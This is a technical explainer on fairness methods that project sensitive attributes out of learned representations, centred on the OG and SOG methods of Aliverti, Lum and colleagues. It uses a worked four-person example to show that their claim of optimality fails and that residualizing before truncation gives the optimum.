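# Removing sensitive attributes from learned representations by low-rank orthogonal projection

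## Representations, group labels and projections

A representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a machine learning model produces from an input such as a chest X-ray, a word or a defendant's criminal record. Other models then use the list in place of the input. A hospital might run every scan through one large image model, store a few hundred numbers per patient, and fit several small diagnostic models to those numbers. This saves compute, but any information the numbers contain about a patient's race or sex also reaches every diagnostic model.

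A sensitive attribute $Z$ is a group membership, such as race or sex, that predictions should not depend on. The task label $Y$ is the outcome a model should predict, such as re-arrest within two years, and $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction.

One way to remove $Z$ from a representation, using only linear algebra, is to stack everyone's data into a matrix, find the part that correlates with the group labels, and subtract it. *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (Aliverti, Lum and colleagues, 2018) applies this to a compressed copy of the matrix and calls the method OG, for "orthogonal to groups". The group need not be a protected one. $Z$ is race in one of the paper's two case studies and the brain scanner used in the other.

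### Why deleting the column is not enough

Leaving race or sex out of the input, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails because other features, known as proxies, correlate with the sensitive attribute. Location is a standard example, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues called this problem redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They cited an informal study of Facebook in which the stated preferences of a man's male friends predicted whether he was interested in men, so deleting that field from his own profile would hide very little. Redlining, the denial of financial services to neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour, also uses location as a proxy.

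A proxy can be a single feature, like the first name on a résumé, or a combination of features that each look harmless alone. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, therefore measured proxies jointly by training a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other features and recording its AUC (area under the ROC curve, or AUROC). For two groups, the AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

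The value for sex in Adult, a US census dataset on income, was 0.93. It was only 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in Florida, and 0.998 for sex in a large set of chest X-rays.

Deleting the proxies too may not remove the sensitive information. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) includes a version of the Adult dataset without the features most correlated with the sensitive attribute. A classifier could still predict that attribute from the remaining features, and the models trained for the actual task performed worse.

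Ceccon and colleagues are more positive. They deleted features one by one, starting with those most correlated with the attribute, until it could be predicted no better than by guessing. They found that weaker proxies limited the harm from biased training labels. When they flipped 20% of the favourable labels of women in Adult to unfavourable, the gap between men and women in true positive rate (the share of truly favourable cases that the model gets right) rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Flipping the same share for the disadvantaged racial group in Folktables, an employment dataset with weak proxies, left the gap at 0.05. Deletion can therefore work if it goes far enough, but the model loses every feature deleted along the way.

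Each number in a learned representation mixes many properties of the input, so there is usually no single column to delete to remove a sensitive attribute. These properties can include ones no person would notice. Aliverti and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that picked up invisible traces of each hospital's imaging equipment and used them because some hospitals had both distinctive machines and more pneumonia.

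Researchers test whether a representation encodes an attribute by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), probes on representations from the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO reached AUCs of 0.90 for age, 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex on the CheXpert dataset. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports similar probes for sex on four brain-scan models that had not been trained to recognise it. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two sexes, ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 depending on the model and the dataset.

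A weak probe can miss information that a stronger one finds. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), linear probes failed to detect race in some models while a small neural network succeeded. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that a diagnostic model uses it, a caution the same paper makes.

### The data matrix and its singular values

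Let $X$ be an $n \times p$ matrix in which each row represents a person and each column a feature. The small example below has four people in two groups and three features.

| Person | $Z$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Every column has mean zero, which simplifies the arithmetic (with real data, one subtracts the column means first). Feature 1 is 1.5 times the group label. Features 2 and 3 each average zero in both groups.

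The Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $X$. For this table the squares add up to 14, so $\|X\|_F = \sqrt{14}$. If $\tilde X$ is an altered version of $X$, then $\|X-\tilde X\|_F^2$ is the total squared change in the entries. OG uses this quantity to measure information loss and aims to make it as small as possible.

An orthogonal projection sends a vector to the nearest point of some line, plane or larger subspace. As a matrix $P$ it satisfies $P^T=P$ and $P^2=P$, since projecting a second time changes nothing. The matrix $I-P$, where $I$ is the identity, keeps the remainder, which lies at right angles to the subspace. To project onto the line through $Z$, use

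$$P_Z = Z(Z^TZ)^{-1}Z^T.$$

$P_Z$ leaves the column for feature 1 unchanged because that column already lies on the line. It maps the columns for features 2 and 3 to zeros.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple layers, ordered by size:

$$X = V\Sigma U^T = \sigma_1 v_1u_1^T + \sigma_2 v_2u_2^T + \dots$$

Each $u_j$ is a direction in feature space, each $v_j$ is a pattern across people, and the singular value $\sigma_j\ge 0$ is the strength of that layer. The $u_j$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the $v_j$. (Many textbooks swap the letters $U$ and $V$; this order follows Aliverti and colleagues.) In the small table the columns are already at right angles, so the layers are the three features, and the singular values are the column lengths 3, 2 and 1. Their squares must again add up to 14.

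A truncated SVD keeps only the $k$ largest layers. No other matrix built from $k$ layers is closer to $X$ in Frobenius norm, and the squared error is the sum of the squared singular values dropped. With $k=2$ the table loses feature 3, for a squared error of 1 out of 14, or about 7%. With $k=1$ it loses features 2 and 3, for a squared error of 5, and the remaining feature is a copy of the group label. Compression alone therefore can't be relied on to remove the group label, because it keeps whatever varies most, and that may well be the group.

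When each column has mean zero, truncated SVD is the same as principal component analysis (PCA). *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes PCA as projecting each person's feature vector $x$ to $UU^Tx$, where $U$ holds the top $k$ directions.

### Multiplying from the left and from the right

Residualization regresses each feature on the group labels and keeps the residuals. This is the same as multiplying $X$ on the left, across people, by the $n\times n$ matrix $I-P_Z$. It requires each person's label because the amount it subtracts depends on their group.

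Direction removal deletes fixed directions of the feature space by multiplying $X$ on the right by a $p\times p$ matrix such as $I-uu^T$, where $u$ is a unit vector. Labels help to choose $u$, but the same matrix can then be applied to a new person's row without a label.

On the small table, residualization and direction removal with $u=(1,0,0)$ both turn feature 1 into zeros and leave the other features unchanged. They match because the table is so tidy, and on real data the results generally differ. In practice, a lender that does not know an applicant's race can apply direction removal to the application but cannot residualize it. OG uses residualization, which it applies to a truncated SVD.

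### Zero covariance is weaker than independence

The covariance of a feature with $Z$ is the average product of their deviations from their means. For two groups, it is zero exactly when the feature has the same mean in both, as Kleindessner and colleagues point out. Statistical independence is a much stronger condition, which requires that the features give no information about $Z$.

The table shows the gap. After either projection, these values remain:

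| Person | $Z$ | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both features have zero covariance with $Z$, as does every weighted sum of them, so a linear regression cannot predict $Z$ better than a constant guess. But the sign of the product of the two features is the group label for all four people. The features rise and fall together in the first group and move in opposite directions in the other, a difference that comparing means cannot detect.

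Aliverti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can leave some nonlinear dependence. They suggest, among other things, adding products of features to $X$ as extra columns before projecting. Here that would turn the product column into zeros, and a linear model trained on the enlarged table would be safe. But a model that can multiply features could rebuild the product from features 2 and 3, which both remain.

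One reason to require only zero covariance is that it is always attainable and takes little computation. Kleindessner and colleagues start from the stronger requirement that no function of the projected data should reveal the group, and observe that for some datasets no linear projection to the desired number of dimensions can meet it. They also show that zero covariance is enough when each group follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the groups differ only in their means, because equalising the means then makes the projected data fully independent of the group. How closely real embeddings resemble this case is an empirical question.

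### Measuring fairness in the predictions

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no prediction,

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=z)=\Pr(\hat Y=1)\quad\text{for every group } z.$$

Demographic parity is also called statistical parity. If a representation is independent of $Z$, the predictions of any model that uses only that representation satisfy this condition. Repairing the representation is therefore attractive because it can be done once, instead of repairing each model.

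Two numbers measure how far a classifier is from demographic parity. The statistical parity difference is the rate of favourable predictions in the advantaged group minus the rate in the disadvantaged group, so zero is ideal. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, so one is ideal. In the copy of Adult that Ceccon and colleagues used, 31.25% of the men and 11.36% of the women earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. A perfectly accurate classifier would therefore have a difference of about 0.20 and a ratio of about 0.36 on this data. No classifier can be perfectly accurate and satisfy demographic parity when the groups' true rates differ, so some loss of accuracy is expected after a successful removal.

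The usual threshold for the ratio, 0.8, comes from US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024) include guidelines from 1978 under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps may not if they are based on small numbers.

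The rule's legal standing is now weak. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department found the guidelines unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office (OPM) has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared. The rule's legal status does not affect the use of 0.8 as a threshold for comparing algorithms.

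Equal group means do not guarantee a good disparate impact ratio, even for a linear model. If a model scores each person in the projected table by adding features 2 and 3, the scores are 1.5 and −1.5 in one group and 0.5 and −0.5 in the other, so both groups average zero. If everyone who scores above 1 is approved, only person A qualifies. The approval rates are then one half and zero, which gives a statistical parity difference of 0.5 and a disparate impact ratio of 0. The rates can differ despite the equal means because the cut-off is a nonlinear step.

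Demographic parity can also miss discrimination within a group, because equal rates for the whole group don't limit how a system treats people inside it. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser whose system satisfies parity for HIV-positive people, the protected group, but can still single out the subset who have AIDS.

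## The closed-form solution and the information it loses

OG replaces the data matrix with a simpler one that has no covariance with the group label. Aliverti and colleagues write the new matrix as a product, $\tilde X = SU^T$. The columns of the $p\times k$ matrix $U$ are $k$ directions in feature space. The $n\times k$ matrix $S$ holds each person's scores, which are their coordinates along those directions. The problem is to find

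$$\min_{S,U}\ \|X-SU^T\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad U^TU=I_k,\quad Z^TS=0.$$

The condition $U^TU=I_k$ makes the directions unit vectors at right angles to each other, and $Z^TS=0$ makes every column of scores orthogonal to the group label. Each column of $\tilde X$ is a weighted sum of the columns of $S$, so it is orthogonal to the label too. Constraining the scores instead of the features reduces the number of constraints from $p$, which may be in the thousands, to $k$, which may be a few dozen.

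### Deriving the formula

Suppose that the directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are already known and only the scores are missing. Lagrange multipliers are a standard tool for minimising under constraints. One adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number, and chooses the numbers at the end so that the constraints hold. OG has one constraint for each column of scores, which gives

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\|x_i-\sum_{j=1}^k s_{ij}u_j\Big\|^2+\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^k\lambda_j\sum_{i=1}^n s_{ij}z_i .$$

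Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of person $i$, $s_{ij}$ is their score on direction $j$, and $z_i$ is their group label. The factors $1/n$ and $2/n$ only simplify the algebra.

Because the directions have length one and are at right angles, the squared distance for person $i$ expands to

$$\|x_i\|^2-2\sum_j s_{ij}\,x_i^Tu_j+\sum_j s_{ij}^2 .$$

No two different scores are multiplied together, so one can minimise over each score separately. Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $s_{ij}$ to zero gives

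$$s_{ij}=x_i^Tu_j-\lambda_jz_i .$$

The term $x_i^Tu_j$ is the score the person would have without the constraint. The solution subtracts a multiple of their group label from it, and the constraint $\sum_i z_is_{ij}=0$ fixes the multiple:

$$\lambda_j=\frac{\sum_i z_i\,x_i^Tu_j}{\sum_i z_i^2}.$$

This is the least-squares slope from regressing the unconstrained scores on $Z$, so the best scores are the residuals of that regression. In matrix form, $S=(I-P_Z)XU$, with $P_Z=Z(Z^TZ)^{-1}Z^T$ as before.

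Everything so far holds for any choice of directions. To choose them, Aliverti and colleagues argue that the constraint does not involve $U$, so the best $U$ must be the same as in the problem without the constraint. There the answer is the truncated SVD. Let $V_kD_kU_k^T$ be the $k$ largest layers of $X$, where $D_k$ is the diagonal matrix of the singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$. Since $XU_k=V_kD_k$, the published solution is

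$$\tilde X_{OG}=(I-P_Z)V_kD_kU_k^T .$$

To use the closed-form solution, one computes the SVD of $X$, regresses the $k$ columns of scores on the group label, keeps the residuals, and multiplies them by $U_k^T$ to get back to $p$ features. On the four-person table with $k=2$, the directions are features 1 and 2, so the unconstrained scores are those two columns. The slopes are $6/4=1.5$ for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Subtracting $1.5Z$ from feature 1 turns it into zeros, and feature 2 is unchanged.

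### Centring the data and the labels

The formula's result depends on how $Z$ codes the groups. The table uses 1 and −1, which average zero, but many datasets use 1 and 0. With $Z=(1,1,0,0)$, the projection subtracts the first group's mean from its members and leaves the second group unchanged. Feature 1 becomes 0, 0, −1.5, −1.5, which is orthogonal to $Z$, as the constraint requires, but still identifies everyone's group.

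The remedy is to subtract the mean of $Z$ from $Z$, or to add a column of ones to $Z$, which amounts to a regression with an intercept. Aliverti and colleagues assume an intercept but don't state it in their general formula. Their entry-by-entry version of $P_Z$ contains an additional $1/n$ that only an intercept would produce, and Aliverti's R code for the method, *R/OG.R* (2019), also includes an intercept.

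The features need centring for a different reason. Without it, the largest layer of the SVD mostly describes the average person rather than how people differ. By default, the code also divides each column by its standard deviation, so that a feature measured in dollars does not dominate one measured in years. This scaling changes which layers count as large. On the four-person table, it makes all three columns equally long, so the three singular values tie and the best rank-1 approximation is no longer unique.

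### Several attributes at once

The same formula removes several attributes together if $Z$ has columns for each, and each $\lambda_j$ then becomes a vector of regression coefficients. An attribute with $g$ categories, such as race, needs $g-1$ columns of zeros and ones in addition to the intercept. A numeric attribute such as age can be entered unchanged, but the projection then removes only its linear relationship with the features.

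Using separate columns for race and sex equalizes each feature's average across races and across sexes, but the averages can still differ between combinations of the two. Suppose that $Z$ in the table is race, that A and C are women, and that B and D are men. Feature 2 is then a copy of sex. Projecting out both attributes removes features 1 and 2 and leaves feature 3, which is 0.5 for A and D and −0.5 for B and C. Feature 3 averages zero for each race and each sex, but it differs between the two women and between the two men.

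Adding the product of the two labels as another column of $Z$ would also remove feature 3, leaving nothing in this small table. Real datasets have more people than label combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, and each extra column of $Z$ removes another pattern from the data.

### Computing the solution

Aliverti and colleagues put the cost at $O(nk^2)$, meaning that the number of steps grows in proportion to $nk^2$, and attribute nearly all of it to the truncated SVD. That figure is too low for a general data matrix. It does not depend on $p$, and merely reading the $np$ entries of $X$ takes longer when $p$ is large. Iterative methods need roughly $npk$ steps, which is still fast. (*R/OG.R* calls R's standard SVD function, which computes every layer and then discards those beyond $k$.)

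The regression adds little computation as long as the code avoids building the $n\times n$ matrix $P_Z$, which would have ten billion entries for 100,000 people. The regression needs only the slopes.

### How much information the projection removes

Truncation alone already costs $\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2$, the sum of the squared singular values dropped. To see what OG loses on top of this, split its error into two parts:

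$$X-\tilde X_{OG}=\big(X-V_kD_kU_k^T\big)+P_ZV_kD_kU_k^T .$$

The rows of the first part lie in the directions that the truncation dropped. The rows of the second part lie in the directions it kept. The two parts are therefore at right angles, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up:

$$\|X-\tilde X_{OG}\|_F^2=\sum_{j>k}\sigma_j^2+\|P_ZV_kD_k\|_F^2 .$$

($U_k^T$ drops out of the last term because its rows are orthonormal, so multiplying by it does not change lengths.)

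The added loss, $\|P_ZV_kD_k\|_F^2$, is the part of the kept scores that a regression on the group label can explain. It also has a more readable form when the data are centred:

$$\|P_ZV_kD_k\|_F^2=\sum_{j=1}^k\sigma_j^2R_j^2 ,$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the variance of the pattern $v_j$ that the group label explains. The loss depends on both the strength of a layer and its link to the group. A layer with singular value 10 of which the group explains 1% costs as much as a layer with singular value 1 that is a pure copy of the group. If the label explains none of the kept layers, OG returns the truncated SVD unchanged.

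In the four-person table, the group explains all of the first layer and none of the others, so the added loss is 9 for every $k$.

### Why the solution is not the best of its rank

Aliverti and colleagues state as a lemma that OG gives the best rank-$k$ approximation under the constraint. The four-person table is a counterexample.

With $k=1$, the truncated SVD keeps only feature 1. That feature is a multiple of the group label, so residualization turns it into zeros, and the squared error is 14, the full squared norm of $X$. Residualizing first instead leaves features 2 and 3, and truncating to rank 1 then keeps feature 2. This result is also orthogonal to $Z$, but its squared error is only 10.

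| $k$ | Error of truncated SVD | Added loss | Error of OG | Error when projecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With $k=2$, OG returns feature 2 alone, which is what projecting first achieves with $k=1$. The other layer is empty.

The problem can occur even when no feature copies the label exactly. Suppose the same four people have the values 2, 1, −1, −2 on one feature and 1, −1, −1, 1 on another. The squares add up to 10 for the first feature and 4 for the second, so OG with $k=1$ keeps the first. Residualization then shrinks its values to 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, whose squares add up to 1, so the total error is 13. Projecting first would have kept the second feature, which has the same average in both groups, and the error would have been 10.

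The derivation goes wrong at the choice of $U$. It is true that the constraint does not mention $U$, but the objective depends on $S$ and $U$ together, so restricting the scores changes which directions are best. Substituting the optimal scores $S=(I-P_Z)XU$ into the objective gives

$$\|X-SU^T\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2-\|(I-P_Z)XU\|_F^2 .$$

The best $U$ makes the last term as large as possible, so it contains the top $k$ directions from the SVD of $(I-P_Z)X$. These are the directions in which people vary most within their own groups. The SVD of $X$ would give the wrong directions because it also includes differences between groups, which the projection removes. On the four-person table with $k=1$, OG picks the direction that makes the last term zero, its smallest possible value.

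The lemma's two-sentence proof treats the problem as quadratic with a linear constraint, so that any local minimum is also global, and the OG solution as a stationary point, where small changes have no first-order effect on the objective. But the objective contains the product of $S$ and $U$, so it is not quadratic in the two together, and the constraint $U^TU=I_k$ is not linear. A stationary point of such a problem need not be a minimum, and for most data the OG solution isn't stationary. With two groups, it is stationary only if the difference between the group means lies entirely within the span of the $k$ kept directions or is orthogonal to all of them.

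Dax (2020), in *Low-rank matrix approximations over canonical subspaces*, proves the correct result for a general class of problems that includes this one. The argument starts from any matrix $H$ that satisfies the constraint $Z^TH=0$. By Pythagoras again,

$$\|X-H\|_F^2=\|P_ZX\|_F^2+\|(I-P_Z)X-H\|_F^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every such $H$. It is the unavoidable price of removing the group, 9 in the four-person table. What remains is to approximate $(I-P_Z)X$ as well as possible with rank $k$, and the truncated SVD does that. Truncating does not break the constraint, because every column of $(I-P_Z)X$ is orthogonal to $Z$ and so are the patterns $v_j$ in its SVD. The optimal solution is therefore

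$$\tilde X_{\text{best}}=T_k\big((I-P_Z)X\big),$$

where $T_k$ keeps the $k$ largest layers.

Dax applies the theorem to centring, which is a projection of the same kind because a column has mean zero exactly when it is orthogonal to a column of ones. The closest centred matrix of rank $k$ therefore comes from centring first and then truncating, as is standard in PCA. The corrected version of OG treats the group label the same way as the column of ones.

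### When the order matters

OG and the corrected version agree when $k$ is at least the rank of $X$, because the truncation then drops nothing. In that case, both reduce to residualization of $X$, called Oracle LEACE in later work on language models. They also agree when $Z$ is orthogonal to $X$, since there is nothing to project out. More generally, they agree whenever the added loss is zero, because OG then matches the error of the truncated SVD, and no matrix of rank $k$ can have a lower error.

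The best constrained solution cannot have a smaller error than the truncated SVD, so OG's squared error exceeds the optimum by at most $\|P_ZV_kD_k\|_F^2$. The loss formula remains exact for the published estimator even though the lemma is wrong. A user can compute the added loss from the SVD and the regression. If it is small compared with the total error, the order of the two steps hardly matters.

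The simulations by Aliverti and colleagues show how the size of the problem can vary with $k$. They generated a matrix with 200 features and rank 10, and reported the Frobenius norm of the error, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. With $k=2$, the error was 305.65 for the truncated SVD and 309.03 for OG. The optimum must lie between these, so OG was at most about 1% above it. With $k=9$, the errors were 89.19 and 100.86, so OG was at most about 13% above the optimum. With $k=10$, the truncated SVD reproduced the matrix exactly, while OG had an error of 47.09, which is the optimum in that case.

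Aliverti and colleagues took these simulations as support for the lemma because OG had the smallest error among the methods that adjusted for the group. The comparison did not include plain residualization followed by truncation, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

The mistake affects only how much information survives. Both orders make the features exactly orthogonal to $Z$ and take about the same time to compute. The main practical argument for OG's order is that it can reuse one SVD of $X$ for several choices of $Z$.

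The journal version, *Removing the influence of group variables in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (Aliverti, Lum and colleagues, 2021), keeps the preprint's claim of optimality. Its abstract still claims "minimum information loss" and lists optimality among the theoretical results. Dax does not discuss OG, and there seems to be no published correction. The article has few citations. Aliverti's university record lists 8 in Scopus and 12 in OpenAlex, two databases of academic literature.

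### The sparse variant

Estimates of the directions in $U$ can be unstable when there are more features than people. For such data Aliverti and colleagues propose SOG, for "sparse orthogonal to groups". A sparse direction gives most features a weight of exactly zero. SOG looks for one direction $u$ and one column of scores $s$ at a time:

$$\max_{s,u}\ s^TXu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|u\|_2\le1,\ \ \|u\|_1\le t,\ \ \|s\|_2\le1,\ \ s^TZ=0 .$$

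The norm $\|u\|_2$ is the ordinary length of $u$, and $\|u\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a vector of length one, this sum is 1 if only one feature has a nonzero weight and $\sqrt p$ if all $p$ features have weights of equal size. A small $t$ therefore forces many weights to zero, while a $t$ of $\sqrt p$ or more has no effect.

There is no closed-form solution, so the algorithm starts from a random guess and alternates between two updates. With $u$ fixed, it computes $Xu$, residualizes it on $Z$ and scales the result to length one to get the new $s$. With $s$ fixed, it computes $X^Ts$, moves every entry towards zero by $\theta$, setting entries smaller than $\theta$ in magnitude to zero, and scales the result to length one to get the new $u$. For the second and later layers, it also subtracts from $Xu$ its projection onto the earlier score columns, so that all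 the columns are orthogonal.

SOG avoids OG's mistake by residualizing the scores in every round before it updates the direction. On the four-person table, with no limit on $\|u\|_1$ and equal starting weights on the three features, the weights are in the proportions 0 : 4 : 1 after one round, 0 : 16 : 1 after two, and 0 : 64 : 1 after three. They converge to feature 2 alone, which is the correct answer for $k=1$. With a $\theta$ of 1 in the first round, the weights 0, 4 and 1 would become 0, 3 and 0, and feature 3 would drop out immediately.

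The same is true in general. When $t$ is large enough to have no effect, the two updates together are the power method applied to $(I-P_Z)X$. The power method is a standard way to find the largest layer of an SVD by repeated multiplication, so SOG converges to the optimal solution that OG does not find.

A binding sparsity limit usually makes the directions fit the data less closely. In the simulation with 200 features, SOG's error at $k=10$ was 201.88, compared with 47.09 for OG. Aliverti and colleagues expected the larger error because the true directions were not sparse. But in all four of their simulated settings, linear regressions trained on SOG's output predicted the outcome better than those trained on OG's. In the first setting, the root mean square error (the typical size of a prediction error) was 13.19 with SOG and 15.31 with OG.

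"Information loss" is a limited measure here because the Frobenius norm counts variation in every feature equally, whether or not it is related to $Y$. A weak layer can matter more for the task than a strong one. Correcting the order of operations therefore guarantees that $\tilde X$ is at least as close to $X$, but not that predictions improve.

SOG is also slower. Aliverti's implementation, *R/SOG.R*, stores an $n\times n$ matrix to keep the columns of scores orthogonal, a step marked as inefficient in a code comment. With the 5,000 people in the package's example, that matrix has 25 million entries.

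### Choosing the rank

The paper gives no rule for choosing $k$. *R/OG.R* sets it to a tenth of the number of features by default, but its documentation lists the default as a hundredth. For the 2,278 features in the paper's brain-scan data, these defaults would give 228 and 23 layers. The example in *OG* (2019), the package's help page, uses 30 layers for a matrix that has only 10 substantial ones. In that case, the order of truncation and projection makes almost no difference. In the brain-scan study, Aliverti and colleagues tried ranks of 10, 50 and 100 and reported consistent results.

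A rank that is too low discards differences between people that are unrelated to the group. OG's order of operations makes this worse, since some of its $k$ layers may be nearly empty after the projection. A higher rank retains more detail but also more noise, and it can retain more nonlinear traces of the group, because a model given more layers can still recover whatever it could from the first $k$.

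With the corrected order, the squared error for every possible rank follows from a single SVD:

$$\|P_ZX\|_F^2+\sum_{j>k}\tau_j^2 ,$$

where $\tau_1\ge\tau_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $(I-P_Z)X$. The first term sets a floor. In the four-person table it is 9 out of 14, so 64% of the squared entries are lost at any rank. If the second term falls steeply and then levels off, the bend is a natural place to cut. When the matrix is meant for one known task, it is probably better to try several ranks and compare how well the resulting models predict $Y$ on held-out data.

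### Which models the guarantee covers

Aliverti and colleagues state in their abstract that predictions from any algorithm will be statistically independent of the group. Their derivation shows only that predictions that are weighted sums of the features have zero covariance with $Z$. In the body of the paper, they do restrict their attention to models that are linear in the features.

The paper's list of models includes generalised linear models such as logistic regression, which computes a linear score and then converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. For logistic regression, the guarantee applies to the score but not to the probability. Suppose a logistic regression on the projected four-person table adds features 2 and 3 and subtracts 2. The scores are −0.5 and −3.5 in the first group and −1.5 and −2.5 in the second, so both groups average −2. But the probabilities average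 about 20% in the first group and 13% in the second. If the model predicted re-arrest, it would rate the first group as riskier on average, even though every feature has the same mean in both groups.

The guarantee is also exact only for the people whose data went into the regression on $Z$. In their simulations, Aliverti and colleagues applied OG separately to the training and test data, using the group labels of each. The test predictions therefore had exactly zero correlation with the group in every split. This shows that the algebra works, but it is not evidence that a projection learned on one set of people works for others.

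Running OG separately on one new person does not work, because centering a single person's features sets them all to zero. Instead, a user can keep the slopes $\lambda_j$ from the training data and compute the new person's scores as $x^Tu_j-\lambda_jz$. *R/OG.R* returns the scores and directions but not the slopes, so the user would have to save the slopes separately. In a new population, the covariance between these scores and $z$ is only approximately zero, depending on how closely that population resembles the training data.

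This alternative still needs the new person's label $z$. Suppose a fifth person, added to the four in the table, has a value of 2 on feature 1, where the slope is 1.5. The adjusted value is 0.5 if the person belongs to the first group and 3.5 if they belong to the second. Replacing an unknown label with its average, zero, would leave the value at 2.

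## Race in recidivism prediction and scanners in brain imaging

Aliverti and colleagues built OG for two problems that researchers had mostly treated separately. The older one comes from genomics, where laboratories measure the activity of thousands of genes in batches, and samples from the same batch share distortions caused by the equipment rather than by biology. Statisticians correct for these distortions using methods known as batch correction or, more generally, removal of unwanted variation.

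An early method, published by Alter and colleagues in 2000, computes an SVD of the gene data, drops the layer that seems to reflect technical differences, and rebuilds the matrix from the rest. This also discards any biology in that layer, whereas OG subtracts only the part of each layer that the batch label explains. ComBat, which Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published in 2007, estimates how each batch shifts and stretches each gene's values and then undoes those changes. It pools information across genes so that the estimates stay usable in small batches. Brain researchers later adopted ComBat for scans from several sites. *Assessment of ComBat Harmonization Performance on Structural Magnetic Resonance* (Tassi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the site can affect such scans more than the disease does. Aliverti and colleagues note that genomics researchers mostly judged such corrections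 by plotting the adjusted data, and rarely by testing predictions on new samples.

The other problem is race in criminal risk assessment. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, adjusted criminal records one feature at a time. If the first feature is the number of prior offences, a defendant at the 80th percentile within their own racial group receives the value at the 80th percentile of all defendants. For the next feature, the percentile is relative to people of the same race with the same values on the features already adjusted. Accounting for the earlier features matters because adjusting each feature separately can leave combinations of features that still differ by race.

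If the percentiles are right, the adjusted features are fully independent of race, a much stronger property than OG's zero covariance. But each percentile comes from a regression model that someone has to choose and check. Johndrow and Lum had six features (age, sex, adult priors and three counts of juvenile offences) and advised against automating this work. They also co-wrote the OG paper, which calls the procedure burdensome for 64 features. The procedure would be unworkable for thousands of features.

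### Simulated data

Aliverti and colleagues first compared OG and its sparse variant SOG with ComBat and PSVA, a batch correction method based on matrix decomposition. In the basic setting, 1,000 people each have 10 hidden scores, which generate 200 features. A coin flip assigns each person to a group, and the group shifts the person's scores. The outcome is a weighted sum of the shifted scores plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the other settings differs from the basic one in one way: the outcome doesn't depend on the group, there are 200 people and 1,000 features, or there are as many hidden scores as features.

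The table gives the root mean square error of linear regressions in each setting, averaged over 50 random splits. Each split used three quarters of the people for training and the rest for testing.

| Setting | Unadjusted SVD | ComBat | PSVA | OG | SOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 21.48 | 20.73 | 17.49 | 15.31 | 13.19 |
| Outcome unrelated to group | 15.75 | 15.37 | 13.99 | 11.54 | 10.36 |
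| More features than people | 26.38 | 25.78 | 22.93 | 18.87 | 16.15 |
| As many scores as features | 45.12 | 44.74 | 45.70 | 42.20 | 41.93 |

OG and SOG have the lowest errors in every setting, but all the errors are strangely large. When the outcome is unrelated to the group, a regression that recovered the hidden scores should have an error close to 1. If the hidden scores have variance 1, the design implies that the outcome typically has a standard deviation of about 9 or 10 in the first three settings and in the forties in the last. Predicting the average for everyone would therefore do about as well as the best method in the table, and often better.

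The likely cause is that the training and test data were processed separately. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and layers of similar strength can mix or change places, so the third score in the test set may not measure the same thing as the third score in the training set. Coefficients learned on the training set are then wrong for the test set. If the predictions vary as much as the outcome but are unrelated to it, the error is $\sqrt2$ times the outcome's standard deviation, or about 14 for a standard deviation of 10.

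The unadjusted column should be worse still. Its regressions used the vectors $v_j$, which have length one in both sets, so their entries are $\sqrt3$ times as large in the test set, which is a third the size of the training set. That would raise the error to twice the standard deviation, $\sqrt2$ times what a regression on ordinary scores would give. The reported errors for unadjusted data are 1.40, 1.36 and 1.40 times those for OG in the first three settings. This evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that the table mostly reflects the mismatch between training and test scores rather than how much signal each method preserves.

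Adjusting the test set with its own group labels also guarantees that OG's correlation with the group is zero there, so even random coefficients would have produced that result. ComBat doesn't guarantee zero correlation, and it reduced the correlation without eliminating it. PSVA reduced it only modestly and inconsistently.

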